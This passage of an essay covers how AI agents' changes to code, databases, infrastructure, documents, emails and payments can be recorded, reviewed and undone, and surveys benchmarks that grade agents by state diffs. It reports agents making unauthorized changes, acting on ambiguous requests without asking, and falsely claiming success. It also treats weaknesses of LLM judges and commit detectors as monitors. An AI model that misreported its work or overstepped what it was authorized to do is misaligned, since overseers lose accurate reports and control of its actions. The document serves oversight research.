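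Most of the signal came from the message and the size of the change. A detector given only the messages did as well as one given both messages and diffs, with an AUC of 0.859, while one given only the diffs reached 0.716. Another detector used three numbers (words in the message, changed lines and changed files) and reached 0.789, almost the same as a model with 32 measurements. The researchers then paired Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar message length and change size from the same repository and month. On these pairs, the 32-measurement model's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than chance.

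The diff usually contains little evidence about who wrote it, so a user who tells the agent to keep its messages short, or who writes her own, would remove much of what these detectors rely on. The detectors also learn the habits of particular tools. A detector based on vocabulary scored only 0.524 on Claude Code's commits when its training data included none of them. General language models did not solve this problem. GPT-6 Sol, given 16 labeled examples, scored 0.802 on a smaller sample, about the same as the simpler detectors.

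The precision figure may be too low. Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if it had no recognizable sign of AI, so some of the apparent false alarms may be agent commits that nobody disclosed. Also, all the agent commits in the test came from people who had left the signature in place. People who remove it may also edit the message, which would make their commits harder to detect. The researchers plan to inspect the high-scoring commits labeled human by hand, which should help with the first problem but not the second.

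One recommendation is that toolmakers record an agent's involvement at commit time, in a form that survives later edits and squash merges. Signed information would be better than an optional line of text. Such a record would show that an agent took part, but it wouldn't explain why, for example, a retry limit is 5.

### Trailers for reasons

Stetsenko proposes that agents record their reasons in trailers, under a set of conventions called Lore. The first line of the message gives the purpose of the change, and the trailers record what the author knew when making the decision. For the retry limit, an agent might write:

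```
Stop uploads from failing on slow connections

Customers report timeouts on hotel Wi-Fi.

Constraint: The server cannot resume a partial upload
Rejected: Allow 10 attempts | could overload the server
Tested: Simulated connection that fails four times
Not-tested: Load on the live server with five attempts
Directive: Check server load before raising the limit again
```

In other trailers, the author rates their confidence, how much of the program the change might affect and how easily someone could undo it. All of them are optional. Before an agent edits a file, it can run a command that lists earlier decisions about that file. An agent asked next year to make uploads more reliable would see that someone had already considered allowing ten attempts, and why they decided against it.

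The Not-tested trailer is probably the most useful for a reviewer, because she can see where evidence is missing and look there. Linux kernel documentation for agents that fix bugs similarly requires an agent that couldn't build or test its fix to say so explicitly. Maintainers waste too much time on untested fixes, according to the same documentation.

The rule about the first line is more questionable because it leaves out the change. Under the kernel's rules, the first line should give both the change and the reason. Someone skimming "Stop uploads from failing on slow connections" wouldn't learn that the commit affects how often the program contacts the server.

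Stetsenko argues that writing all this needn't take people too long, because an agent already has the relevant information in its working context and people only have to review the text. He concedes that they may approve poor entries without reading them, and that a structured format doesn't make the contents true.

Nobody has tested whether Lore works. Stetsenko suggests a trial in which two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with Conventional Commits. He would measure how often agents complete their tasks, how long they take to find a correct solution, how often they repeat rejected ideas and how many rounds of review they need. With only two teams, the better result might come from the better team. The trial also couldn't show whether any benefit came from the trailers or just from longer explanations. A third group that wrote its reasons in ordinary sentences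 would help separate these two effects.

The closest evidence comes from repair attempts by Jiang and colleagues, in which an accurate commit message helped one agent and a false one hindered another. A false Constraint could do the same harm, and a false Directive might do more, since a Directive is an instruction to later agents.

True reasons can also go out of date. If the company replaces its server with one that can resume partial uploads, the Constraint above will be wrong, but the message will still contain it. Stetsenko argues that a commit message, unlike separate documentation, can't stop matching the code, because both belong to one unchangeable object. That holds only for the diff in that commit. Lore includes a command for finding constraints that may be outdated, but somebody still has to check them.

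### Short reasons or full transcripts

Other tools keep the whole conversation. Git-ai, as Stetsenko describes it, records which lines an agent wrote and links each one to the agent, the model and the original transcript. Another agent that comes across a puzzling line can then check the transcript to find out what the person wanted. This is more precise than a trailer such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which covers the whole commit. If our developer wrote the test herself and the agent changed only the retry limit, git-ai could show that.

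Stetsenko estimates that the transcript of a conversation about one feature may run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while the corresponding Lore message has about a dozen trailers. Few reviewers will read a full transcript for a two-line change, and an agent that had to read one for every earlier commit would have little room left for its own task. But someone has to decide what goes into the trailers. If the agent didn't realize that the number of users on slow connections mattered, it will leave that out, and the information might survive only in the transcript.

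Transcripts also raise more serious privacy problems. Our developer may have pasted in a complaint containing a customer's name and address, and the output of a command may include a password. If she stores the transcript in the Git history and publishes it, removing it later means rewriting every commit that follows, and other people may already have copies. A company can restrict or delete a log on its own server much more easily. Short trailers are safer because a person can read all of them before committing, although they can also contain private details.

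A log kept outside the commit may disappear. GitHub describes the link in the `Agent-Logs-Url` trailer as permanent, but it works only as long as GitHub keeps the log and the reader has permission to see it. Many older links in commit messages have stopped working. The commit's hash covers the link but not the log, so someone could change the log without changing the commit. If the trailer also contained a hash of the log, anyone with a copy of the log could check whether it had been changed.

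The strongest argument for keeping logs is that they don't depend entirely on what the agent reports. Yang and colleagues could identify unfaithful reports only because they had the logs. A trailer such as "Tested: Simulated connection that fails four times" is a claim by the agent, and an agent that mistakenly reports a test as run will make the same error in a trailer as in a final report.

However, only part of a log is independent in this way. The program that runs the agent records the commands and their outputs, so these are good evidence of what happened. The agent writes the "internal monologue" itself, so an explanation there may be as wrong as one in the commit message. If the log shows that the agent read a customer's complaint before it changed the limit, the stated reason is more credible, but the agent may still have chosen 5 for another reason.

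For most commits, a few accurate trailers are probably enough for the reviewer, as long as they link to a log that somebody can open if there is a dispute. In a squash merge, whoever writes the new message can delete both that link and the reasons for the change. The main history will then show a new retry limit, for example, under one author's name, with no sign that an agent chose it.

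## Data, infrastructure and documents: where a comparable diff exists

Even if a squash merge deletes every reason for a change, anyone with the repository can still recompute what changed. That may not be possible when an agent edits a customer database, sets up servers or rewrites a contract. The pairing of a diff with a message works for code because five conditions mostly hold:

1. The snapshots capture the state that matters.
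2. Software can compute the diff without the author's help.
3. A person can read the diff.
4. Someone can review the change before it takes effect.
5. Someone can undo it afterwards.

Even code meets these conditions only partly. A commit's snapshot leaves out untracked files and server restarts, and reverting a change to a retry limit doesn't help customers whose uploads failed while the server was overloaded.

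DoltHub, which makes a version-controlled database called Dolt, thinks these conditions explain why coding agents became popular before other agents. DoltHub's *Agentic Systems Need Version Control* argues that coding agents often make mistakes, but that people can see and undo them. This is plausible, though DoltHub has a product to sell, and coding agents also benefit from automated tests and plenty of code to learn from.

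### Rows in a version-controlled database

Dolt is a SQL database with commits, branches and merges like Git's, but its commits record tables instead of files.

DoltHub's *Efficient Diff on Prolly-Trees* (2020) describes how Dolt finds the rows that differ between two versions of a table. Dolt keeps the rows in sorted order, divides them into chunks and gives each chunk a hash. Chunks higher up contain the hashes of the chunks below them, up to a single root. If two versions have the same root hash, the table hasn't changed. Otherwise, Dolt goes down a level and skips every chunk whose hash is the same in both versions, so finding one changed row among a million takes very little work.

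Dolt then matches rows by their primary key, a value such as a customer number that identifies each row. If customer 1042's retry limit goes from 3 to 5, Dolt reports one modified row, with the old and new values. The key leaves only one way to match the rows, whereas a text diff can often match lines in several ways. If the key itself changes, Dolt reports a deletion and an insertion instead of a modified row, according to DoltHub's *Diff*. It reports every modification this way in a table without a primary key.

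The snapshots miss anything that happens between commits. Suppose an agent working on the live data changes a limit from 3 to 50, notices the mistake an hour later, changes it to 5 and only then commits. The diff shows 3 becoming 5, although the server may have used 50 for an hour. Comparing distant commits can also hide changes. If a row changed in ten commits, a comparison of the first and last versions shows it once, as DoltHub's *Dolt Diff Magic* (2022) points out. Dolt has a separate table that lists the change in each commit. It doesn't version tables that users tell it to ignore.

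Commit messages for data can be as poor as those for code. The sample history in DoltHub's *Dolt SQL Functions* has four messages, "update rating", "change rating", "fixes" and "test", and none of them gives a reason for the change.

### One statement, 40,000 rows

Suppose our developer's company now stores a separate retry limit for each of its 100,000 customers. It asks an agent to raise the limit from 3 to 5 for customers on slow connections. On a branch of the database, the agent runs

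```
UPDATE customers SET max_retries = 5 WHERE max_retries < 5;
```

and commits the result with the message "Raise retry limit from 3 to 5 for customers on slow connections". The statement changes 40,000 rows.

When 40,000 rows change, Dolt's diff is exact, but a reviewer needs something shorter. Dolt prints the old and new versions of each row on separate lines, which makes 80,000 lines, or 1,600 pages at 50 lines a page.

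She could start with Dolt's built-in statistics, which would show 40,000 modified rows, 40,000 modified cells and no added or deleted rows. Every modified row has at least one modified cell, so the equal counts mean that exactly one value changed in each row. That rules out some accidents, such as the agent overwriting whole records. DoltHub recommends this kind of check for data imports, where someone who expected only new rows might find that existing ones had changed.

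To see which values changed, she can query the diff like any other table:

```
SELECT to_connection, from_max_retries, to_max_retries, COUNT(*)
FROM DOLT_DIFF('main', 'agent_branch', 'customers')
GROUP BY to_connection, from_max_retries, to_max_retries;
```

In this example, the result has three lines.

| Connection | Old limit | New limit | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 5 | 31,200 |
| Fast | 3 | 5 | 8,400 |
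| Slow | 0 | 5 | 400 |

The agent made two mistakes that contradict the message. It included 8,400 customers with fast connections, and it turned retries on for 400 customers who had none, perhaps because those customers pay for each attempt.

The reviewer found the first mistake only because she included the connection type, a column that hadn't changed. The message had given her a reason to include it by mentioning slow connections. With a diff this large, the message helps her decide what to count, and a vague message such as "Update limits" would have given her little to test.

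She could also read a random sample. If she reads n of N changed rows, and k of them are wrong, she will miss all the wrong ones with a probability of about

(1 − n/N)ᵏ.

With 50 rows, she is almost certain to see a customer with a fast connection, but has a 39% chance of seeing one of the 400 who had no retries. She would need to read about 300 rows for a 95% chance. If only four rows were wrong, she would need to read about 21,000 for the same chance. A sample is therefore good for finding common mistakes and odd ones she wouldn't have thought to count, but it will usually miss rare ones.

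The shortest description of the change is the UPDATE statement. A programmer would quickly notice that it doesn't mention connections. But Dolt can't recover the statement from the diff. It can turn a diff back into SQL, but in the documentation's example, a single statement that added two rows comes back as two statements. Here it would produce 40,000 statements. If the agent doesn't put the original in the commit message, the reviewer will have to look for it in the session log. The reviewer also still needs the diff, because the statement's effect depends on the data, and the statement doesn't show that 400 customers had a limit of 0.

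The mistakes are harmless as long as the change stays on its branch. If someone merges it and reverts it a week later, each row gets its old value back. Without version control, a hurried repair might set every 5 back to 3, which would give the wrong limit to the 400 customers and to anyone who had 5 all along. But the revert affects only the database, so it doesn't refund customers who paid for extra attempts that week.

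### Infrastructure: a plan is a prediction

Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, sets up servers, networks and similar resources from a text configuration, which a team can keep in Git and diff. But changing "2 servers" to "3 servers" in the file doesn't create a server, and the diff doesn't show what else Terraform would have to do. The team asks Terraform for a plan to see what it would do.

HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes three steps. Terraform reads the current condition of the resources it manages and updates its record of them in a state file. It then compares the configuration with that record and lists the actions that should make the resources match the configuration. Unlike a Git diff, which compares two existing states, a plan compares an existing state with one that doesn't exist yet.

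The prediction can go wrong if the real system has drifted, meaning that someone has changed it without using Terraform. Suppose the configuration asks for two small servers, and our developer changes it to three. On Monday her colleagues approve a plan to add one server. On Tuesday the service slows down, and someone enlarges one of the servers through the cloud provider's website. Because the configuration still asks for small servers, a new plan on Wednesday would add a server and also shrink the enlarged one, which her colleagues didn't approve on Monday.

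By default, Terraform makes a new plan when someone applies a configuration and asks them to approve it, which gives them a chance to notice any difference from an earlier plan. HashiCorp warns that the effect may differ from what the earlier plan showed, and advises users to check the final plan.

Teams that automate this step can save the plan they approved and apply exactly that. HashiCorp promises that the changes Terraform applies will then match the approved ones, but this doesn't cover the state of the whole system. Monday's saved plan would add one small server, leaving the company with two small servers and a large one instead of the three small ones its reviewers expected. Terraform also can't predict some values, such as the address of a server that doesn't exist yet. According to Mintlify's *Execution plans*, which is based on Terraform's documentation, these may stay blank until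 Terraform carries out the plan.

Users can save time by telling Terraform not to check the real resources first, but the plan may then be incomplete or wrong. They can also limit a plan to certain resources, which HashiCorp recommends only in exceptional cases because drift elsewhere may go unnoticed. A plan also never includes a server that someone created by hand and didn't add to Terraform.

Running a second Terraform plan after a change is a useful check. If the plan shows nothing left to do, the resources Terraform manages match the configuration. This plan is closer to a real diff than the first because it is based on the observed state of the resources after the change, which the first plan could only predict.

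A saved plan would complement the commit message, but it can contain readable passwords, so the Mintlify page says never to put one in version control. Reviewers can keep a summary with the secrets removed. Undoing a change is less reliable than in Git. Our developer can restore the old configuration and apply it, but if the change deleted a server that held the only copy of some files, Terraform will create an empty server.

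### Tracked changes and computed comparisons

Word processors can show edits in two ways, only one of which depends on the author. Track Changes in Microsoft Word marks each insertion and deletion as the author makes it, but only while the feature is on. An author who turns it off, edits a paragraph and turns it on again leaves that edit unmarked.

Word's Compare command computes the differences between two finished files, which makes it more like a Git diff. Clio's *Track Changes in Legal Documents*, a guide by a legal software company, recommends it when the other side's lawyer returns a supposedly clean draft. Compare can mark single words or characters, according to Microsoft's *Compare document differences using the legal blackline option*. Git's diff works line by line, so changing one word in a paragraph stored as a single line makes the whole paragraph appear twice. Git shows no readable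 diff for an ordinary Word file, because the file is a compressed archive.

Word's Compare command can also miss edits. In *After track changes compare sees no differences* (2021), a thread on Microsoft's help forum, a user complained that the command had found nothing. Stefan Blom, a volunteer moderator, replied that existing tracked changes could be the reason. Word accepts any tracked changes in the original before comparing, so an edit already tracked there won't show up as a difference.

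Users can choose whether a document comparison includes formatting. If someone has changed one word on a page of a contract and also changed the page's font, a comparison with formatting may mark the entire page, and the word is easy to overlook. Without formatting, the word stands out, but a clause that someone has crossed out with the strikethrough button may look unchanged.

### When one word matters more than a page

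The number of marks on a page is a poor measure of how much a change matters. A 2013 opinion by the State Bar of California's ethics committee, reproduced in Ezel's *CABAR 2013-05-20*, gives an imaginary example. A buyer agrees to pay $5 million for a company, and the seller promises not to compete with it. Near the front, the 50-page draft assigns $2 million of the price to that promise. A provision near the back limits what the buyer can recover for a broken promise to the amount assigned to it. The seller's lawyer changes the $2 million to $1 and adds the rest to the price of the company. The total is still $5 million, but the promise is now practically worthless.

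The lawyer sends a marked copy that, by accident, doesn't show the change. If the buyer's lawyer compared the two drafts himself, he would see the new numbers. To understand them, he would also have to remember the clause near the back, which the comparison wouldn't mark because it hasn't changed.

In another version of the example, the buyer's lawyer makes the change himself, apparently in response to a comment about tax, and doesn't notice how it affects the promise. A diff wouldn't have helped him, because he already knew what he had changed.

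The committee also considered whether the seller's lawyer may stay silent after discovering that his marked copy was defective. In an earlier draft, *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002*, it concluded that silence would be deceit. In the final opinion, it said only that silence "might" be deceit, depending on the circumstances.

The final draft of the 2015 Paris climate agreement said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by cutting their emissions, but the United States insisted on "should". Lederman (2015) explains in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* that "shall" would have created a legal obligation, which American officials apparently thought needed approval from the Senate or from both houses of Congress. They had no prospect of getting it. With "should", the president could join on his own authority. Lederman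 adds that it is hard to say whether the wording affected how well countries complied.

The conference secretariat read the change aloud as one of several "technical corrections", according to Raman and Chiew in *Paris Agreement adopted after last minute 'technical corrections'*. Secretary of State John Kerry considered it a correction because every earlier draft had used different wording. Gurdial Singh Nijar, speaking for a group of developing countries, said it weakened something they had considered essential. Both sides could see which word had changed but disagreed about what kind of change it was.

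A much larger edit to the same treaty mattered far less. The UN's climate body, the UNFCCC, replaced "the Paris Agreement" with "this Agreement" throughout the document, according to its *Editorial corrections to the text*. A program that ranked changes by the number of marked words would have put this one first.

Authors usually explain their edits in a comment or a covering email. A commit's hash ties its message to an exact version of the files, but these explanations have no such link. Edits are easy to undo until the parties sign. After that, restoring an earlier file doesn't change the terms they agreed to.

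### Sent email and payments

Software can record an email without the agent's help. If an agent writes to a customer that the company has fixed the upload problem, comparing the mailbox before and after would show one new message in the sent folder, with its text, recipient and time. Anyone can read this diff. A reviewer can also approve the draft first, and unlike a Terraform plan, the draft is exactly what the agent will send.

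But the record shows only that the message was sent. It may have gone to a spam folder, or the customer may have read it and then canceled her order with a competitor or uploaded her only copy of a file. A diff of the company's mailbox includes none of this, and a second email can correct the first but can't make her forget it or undo what she did.

Payments are similar. The company's bank records show the amount, the date and the account that received the money, but not whether the recipient was owed it or has already spent it. A refund is a new payment that needs the recipient's cooperation or a successful claim through the bank. It restores the balance, but a customer whom the company charged twice may have missed her rent in the meantime.

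Review beforehand matters more for emails and payments than for code, because a mistake the reviewer misses may be impossible to repair. She also needs the reason for the action during that review, not years later, because she can't judge whether the agent should send an email or a payment from its text or amount alone.

The table compares these systems on the five conditions.

| | Captures the state that matters | Diff needs no help from the author | A person can read it | Review before it takes effect | Can be undone |
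|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code in Git | Tracked files only | Yes | Yes, if the change is small and in text | Yes | Yes, for the files |
| Rows in Dolt | Yes, except ignored tables and changes between commits | Yes | Small changes only; large ones need a summary | Yes, on a branch | Yes, for the rows |
| Infrastructure in Terraform | Only the resources it manages | Yes, but a plan is a prediction | Usually | Yes, but the system may drift afterwards | Partly; deleted data may be gone |
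| Word documents | The text, and formatting if selected | With Compare, but not with tracked changes | Yes, but the marks don't show importance | Yes, before anyone signs or sends it | Until someone signs or relies on it |
| Sent email | The message, but not its effect on the recipient | Yes, from the mailbox | Yes | Yes, as a draft | No |
| Payments | Amounts and accounts, but not the effect on the recipient | Yes, from bank records | Yes | Yes, before authorization | Sometimes, through a refund |

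## Agents acting outside code: prototypes and tests

A company that wants to undo an agent's work needs to know what its software has saved. Some tools save successive versions of the agent's notes, and others save the files in its working folder. Neither can restore a customer database or recall an email. Researchers have built tests for outside systems like these that compare what the system contains before and after a task.

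### Commits of an agent's memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so an agent on a long task has to drop or condense parts of its record of the work. *Git Context Controller* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes managing this record with commands modeled on Git's. The agent keeps its notes in a folder called `.GCC/`. It can commit them, start a branch to try another approach, merge branches and look up earlier notes.

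One file holds the overall plan. Each branch also has a log of what the agent observed, thought and did, and a file of summaries. When the agent thinks it has reached a milestone, it makes a commit, which Wu and colleagues write as

(Iₜ, Sₜ, Dₜ) = COMMIT(Hₜ, Sₜ₋₁).

The commit turns the agent's recent log (Hₜ) and previous summary (Sₜ₋₁) into a statement of the branch's purpose (Iₜ), a new summary of all progress so far (Sₜ) and a detailed account of the latest work (Dₜ). The controller then saves the notes and any code changes in an ordinary Git commit, with Sₜ as the message.

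A commit of an agent's memory records the agent's own account of what it did, which can be wrong. Suppose an agent has to notify 50 customers, overlooks three error messages and writes "All customers notified". A diff of its notes will correctly show that this line is new, but the line is false. Each summary builds on the one before, so the error can carry over into later ones. The log would contain the error messages, but the agent would have to go back and read it. In the experiments, when the agent looked up its history, the controller showed it only its most recent commit record.

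The notes seem to help agents finish long tasks. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of web research questions, GPT-5 answered 83.4% correctly with the controller, 81.5% with the best rival method of condensing the record and 79.3% when it simply kept its history. GPT-4.1 gained more over the best rival method, scoring 72.2% against 66.5%. These scores measure whether the agent found the answer, which it can do even if some statements in its notes are false.

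### Snapshots of the workspace

Several coding agents save the project's files while they work. Cline's *Checkpoints* explains that the agent Cline keeps a shadow repository, a second Git repository whose commits stay out of the project's own history. Cline commits the current files there after every file edit or command. If it edits three files in a row, the user gets three checkpoints and can see a diff for each or go back to any of them.

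Some shadow repositories have no commit messages, and software writes the messages in others. Docker's agent stores only file trees, not commits, according to *Snapshots*. LibreFang's *Checkpoint Manager* describes commits whose messages contain the agent's ID, the session, the tool and the start of the file path. These messages don't show why the agent edited the file, but the agent can't use them to overstate what it did. Tabnine saves the conversation and the tool call that the agent was about to make, so a reader can look for the reason there.

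Even changes to files are not always recorded. Anthropic lists several gaps in Claude Code's checkpoints, which track only the edits Claude makes with its file editing tools.

| Agent | When it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each user prompt | Changes by shell commands, edits by most subagents, most edits from outside the session, linked files |
| Cline | After each edit or command | Anything outside the project's files |
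| Docker's agent | At the start and end of each turn | Files that Git ignores, new files over 2 MiB, anything outside the working directory |

If Claude Code deletes a folder with a shell command, rewinding won't bring it back. Claude Code keeps snapshots for only the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them after about 30 days. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history.

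A snapshot of local files can't restore a row in a remote database or an email on someone else's server. Cline's documentation says that with checkpoints, the "cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero", and suggests letting the agent make edits and run commands without approval. That may be reasonable for edits, but a command can also delete a customer from the company's database, and the checkpoint Cline makes afterwards will contain only the project's files.

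### Testing agents by what they changed

Software can compute a state diff, which compares the recorded state of a database or calendar before and after a task. Researchers use state diffs to grade agents, because an agent can write a convincing final message saying it changed a booking when it didn't.

Two benchmarks from 2024 popularized the approach. In tau-bench, an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers, and software compares the final database with the state the task should produce. In AppWorld, agents use simulated apps for tasks such as email, payments and shopping. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) says AppWorld's tests accept different routes to the right result but also detect unwanted changes elsewhere. It says tau-bench partly checks for such changes, while *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) says tau-bench doesn't.

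Pysklo and colleagues built a benchmark in which any unexplained change counts as a failure. It has 224 tasks on copies of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Software saves every table before and after the task and compares the rows by primary key, much as Dolt does. Call the full set of differences Δ, the changes that the task requires A, and the fields that the test ignores, such as timestamps, F. An agent passes only if

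- Δ contains everything in A, and
- every change in Δ is either explained by A or affects only fields in F.

In one task, an agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one, read the other and add a tag if the text mentions Argentina. The correct diff has one deleted file and one new tag. An agent fails if it deletes the wrong copy or also tidies up a neighboring folder. But an agent that adds the tag without reading the file could still produce the correct diff, because reading doesn't change the file.

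Without documentation for the services, DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of nine models, passed 76% of the time, and Llama 4 Scout, the worst, passed 29%. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) is less strict about extra changes. It counts a task as successful if the agent's changes include all the required ones, and that rule alone wouldn't penalize an agent for making others.

Li and colleagues tested newer models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. Their checks also reject wrong, missing or extra changes. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

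| Model | Average success per attempt | Tasks completed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only 0.665²⁰ ≈ 0.03% of them. It had 20 straight successes on almost half, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. A company could therefore learn a lot by testing an agent repeatedly on its own routine jobs, but an agent that handles refunds perfectly may still be unreliable with bookings.

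### Changes that nobody authorized

A correct final state doesn't prove that the agent took only permitted steps. Suppose an agent cancels a meeting by mistake and immediately creates it again. The calendar may look almost the same as before, but every guest has received a cancellation notice.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore examines each change along the way. For 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorized. If W is the set of changes an agent made and A the set of authorized ones, the unauthorized changes are

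W \ A,

everything in W that isn't in A. A small allowance covers routine bookkeeping. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included at least one unauthorized change, and in about half of these the change was visible to someone outside the organization. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

The paper also reports that 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal included an unauthorized change, but this figure includes runs of 45 tasks that had no goal to check. In those tasks, the request was ambiguous and the right response was to ask a question. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan" when there are two. Every run of these tasks counted as having met the goal. The rate in the other 156 tasks, 4.1%, is a much better estimate of how often a successful run includes an unauthorized change.

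### False reports of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares agents' final claims with the recorded state. The larger part of the study uses 9,876 customer service conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, with eight models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 of these conversations. In 616 of those failures, or 36%, the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action, such as a refund.

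A customer who reads such a message doesn't know whether the agent failed. She needs to know how often a claim of success is false. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with such a claim, the share would be

616 / (616 + 8,146) ≈ 7%.

For the airline and retail tasks, the same calculation gives 11% and 12%. In telecom it is well under 1%.

The label applies to a whole conversation rather than to each statement in it, so a labelled agent could have truthfully reported a refund but failed the task because it refunded the wrong amount. Software assigned the label by searching the closing messages of failed runs for phrases such as "has been processed", and human reviewers agreed with its labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%, often after reasoning at length about why the action should have worked.

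Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, where agents record their own verdict in a database. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a verdict. But the models were much older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure also covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always recorded success when they finished.

Other studies report the same problem. In an example from Agent-Diff, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to collect files in a shared hub, received empty responses from the wrong part of the service and reported that it had finished. Li and colleagues note that agents sometimes update the wrong record and report success, but they give no rate. *From Language to Action* (2026) tested models in a simulated robot environment, and every model that failed any trial overestimated its success. DeepSeek V3.1 counted every trial as a success. All these tests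 took place in simulations, so they don't show how often this happens in live company systems.

Asking a second model to read the transcript didn't help much. Advani tried five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several sets of instructions. The best combination had an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. If a company reviewed the 10% of conversations this judge selected, it would find 13% of the false successes. With a simple classifier based on word frequencies, it would find 72%, although half of the flagged conversations would be false alarms. The judges tended to pass conversations that ended with a confident message. Newer models may do better. When Yang and colleagues had one check each claim in coding reports against the session log, it caught most of the unfaithful claims.

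### Thirty-eight merged customers

Suppose our developer's company asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent finds 38 pairs. For each pair, it copies details into one record, deletes the other, and then emails the customer to confirm the details it kept. It reports, "Cleaned up contacts, no data lost."

Our developer compares the database before and after. The customer table has 38 deleted rows and 38 modified ones, which fits "cleaned up contacts". To test "no data lost", she has software search the remaining rows for every value in the deleted ones. Six phone numbers are missing, because the table has room for only one phone number per customer. She also checks the orders table, which the agent never touched. Eleven orders still refer to customer IDs that no longer exist. A diff wouldn't have listed these orders because their rows are unchanged.

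The mail server's log contains 39 messages to 38 addresses. The agent's report didn't mention any emails. The server accepted a message to one customer, but the server's reply got lost, so the agent tried again and the customer received two. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark on how agents recover from errors, separates the request an agent sends, the change the other system makes and the effect the user wanted. An agent that gets no reply knows only that it sent a request. If it repeats the request, it may cause the same change twice without noticing.

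One of the 38 pairs wasn't a duplicate but a father and son with the same name and address. Their records look just like those of one man who changed his phone number. The email to the father contained his son's number. Our developer can read that email in the log, but nothing in it or in the row diff shows that there are two people.

| Part of the work | Row diff | Mail log | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
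| "Cleaned up contacts" | 38 rows deleted, 38 modified | Nothing | Whether each pair was one person |
| "No data lost" | Six phone numbers gone | Nothing | Whether anyone still needed them |
| Emails, which the agent didn't report | Nothing | 39 messages to 38 customers | Whether the company wanted them sent, and what the recipients did |

The company's original request would help determine what was authorized, since it was for a merge and didn't mention contacting customers. If the database keeps earlier versions, she can restore the deleted rows, but the father will still have his son's number.

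### Smaller steps, computed summaries and approval

The agent could have committed each merge separately. This wouldn't have made any merge more accurate. If each had a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 38 were right would still be 0.98³⁸ ≈ 46%. But when the father complained, our developer could have undone the merge he complained about and kept the other 37.

The evidence that smaller steps also prevent mistakes is weak. In Agent-Diff, breaking the work into steps only correlated with higher scores, for six of the nine models, and a language model identified which runs had used this strategy. In the tests by Li and colleagues, insurance tasks required 4.7 actions on average and hotel bookings 8.8, yet models succeeded less often on insurance (33%) than on bookings (40%). This shows that a short job isn't necessarily easy, but the two kinds of task differ in many ways, so it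 doesn't show that splitting a job is useless. In the small experiment by di Biase and colleagues, splitting a pull request didn't help reviewers find more bugs.

A second remedy is for separate software to write a summary from the state diff and the mail log. In this case the summary might read: "38 customers deleted, 38 modified. 6 phone numbers no longer in any record. 39 emails sent to 38 addresses." The agent's beliefs don't affect these counts, so the summary would have contradicted "no data lost" and revealed the emails. The software should compute the numbers with fixed rules, since a language model could misstate them.

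There is good evidence that checking the state catches failures that can be missed by reading the text alone. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) compared tasks in which two models had to change real records with versions in which they only described the changes, and concluded that judging only the text can overestimate an agent's performance. Advani's low rate for telecom may also be relevant, because the simulated customer there could check the result independently. But telecom was only one type of service, and other differences could explain the rate.

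These benchmarks include a list of the correct changes, written in advance, which most companies don't have. Without one, software can report 38 deletions but can't determine whether that number is correct. Somebody also has to think to check the orders table. The benchmarks tested agents, not the people who would read such summaries, so they don't measure how many mistakes a reviewer would catch.

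Approval before irreversible steps is the only one of these remedies that could have stopped the emails. The agent could do the merges on a branch of the database, and the mail software could hold the messages until our developer had looked at both. Relying on the agent to ask would be risky. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, every model had instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but the models made a change anyway in 38.8% of the ambiguous runs. The `Reversibility` trailer that Stetsenko proposes has the same problem, because the agent rates its own change as clean, in need of a migration or irreversible. An agent that wrongly rated the emails as clean could skip the approval. Holding every outgoing message for approval would avoid relying on the agent's judgment.

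If our developer had to approve 38 emails one by one, she would probably stop reading them after the first few. It would be better to show her the common text once, with a list of recipients and the details that differ. She might still miss something, as 54 of 106 reviewers did when they overlooked a wrong discount even though the correct rule was a few lines above it. But she would have a good chance of noticing the missing phone numbers before any customer heard about the merge. She would probably still approve the email to the father, and she might learn only from his reply that he has a son with the same name.
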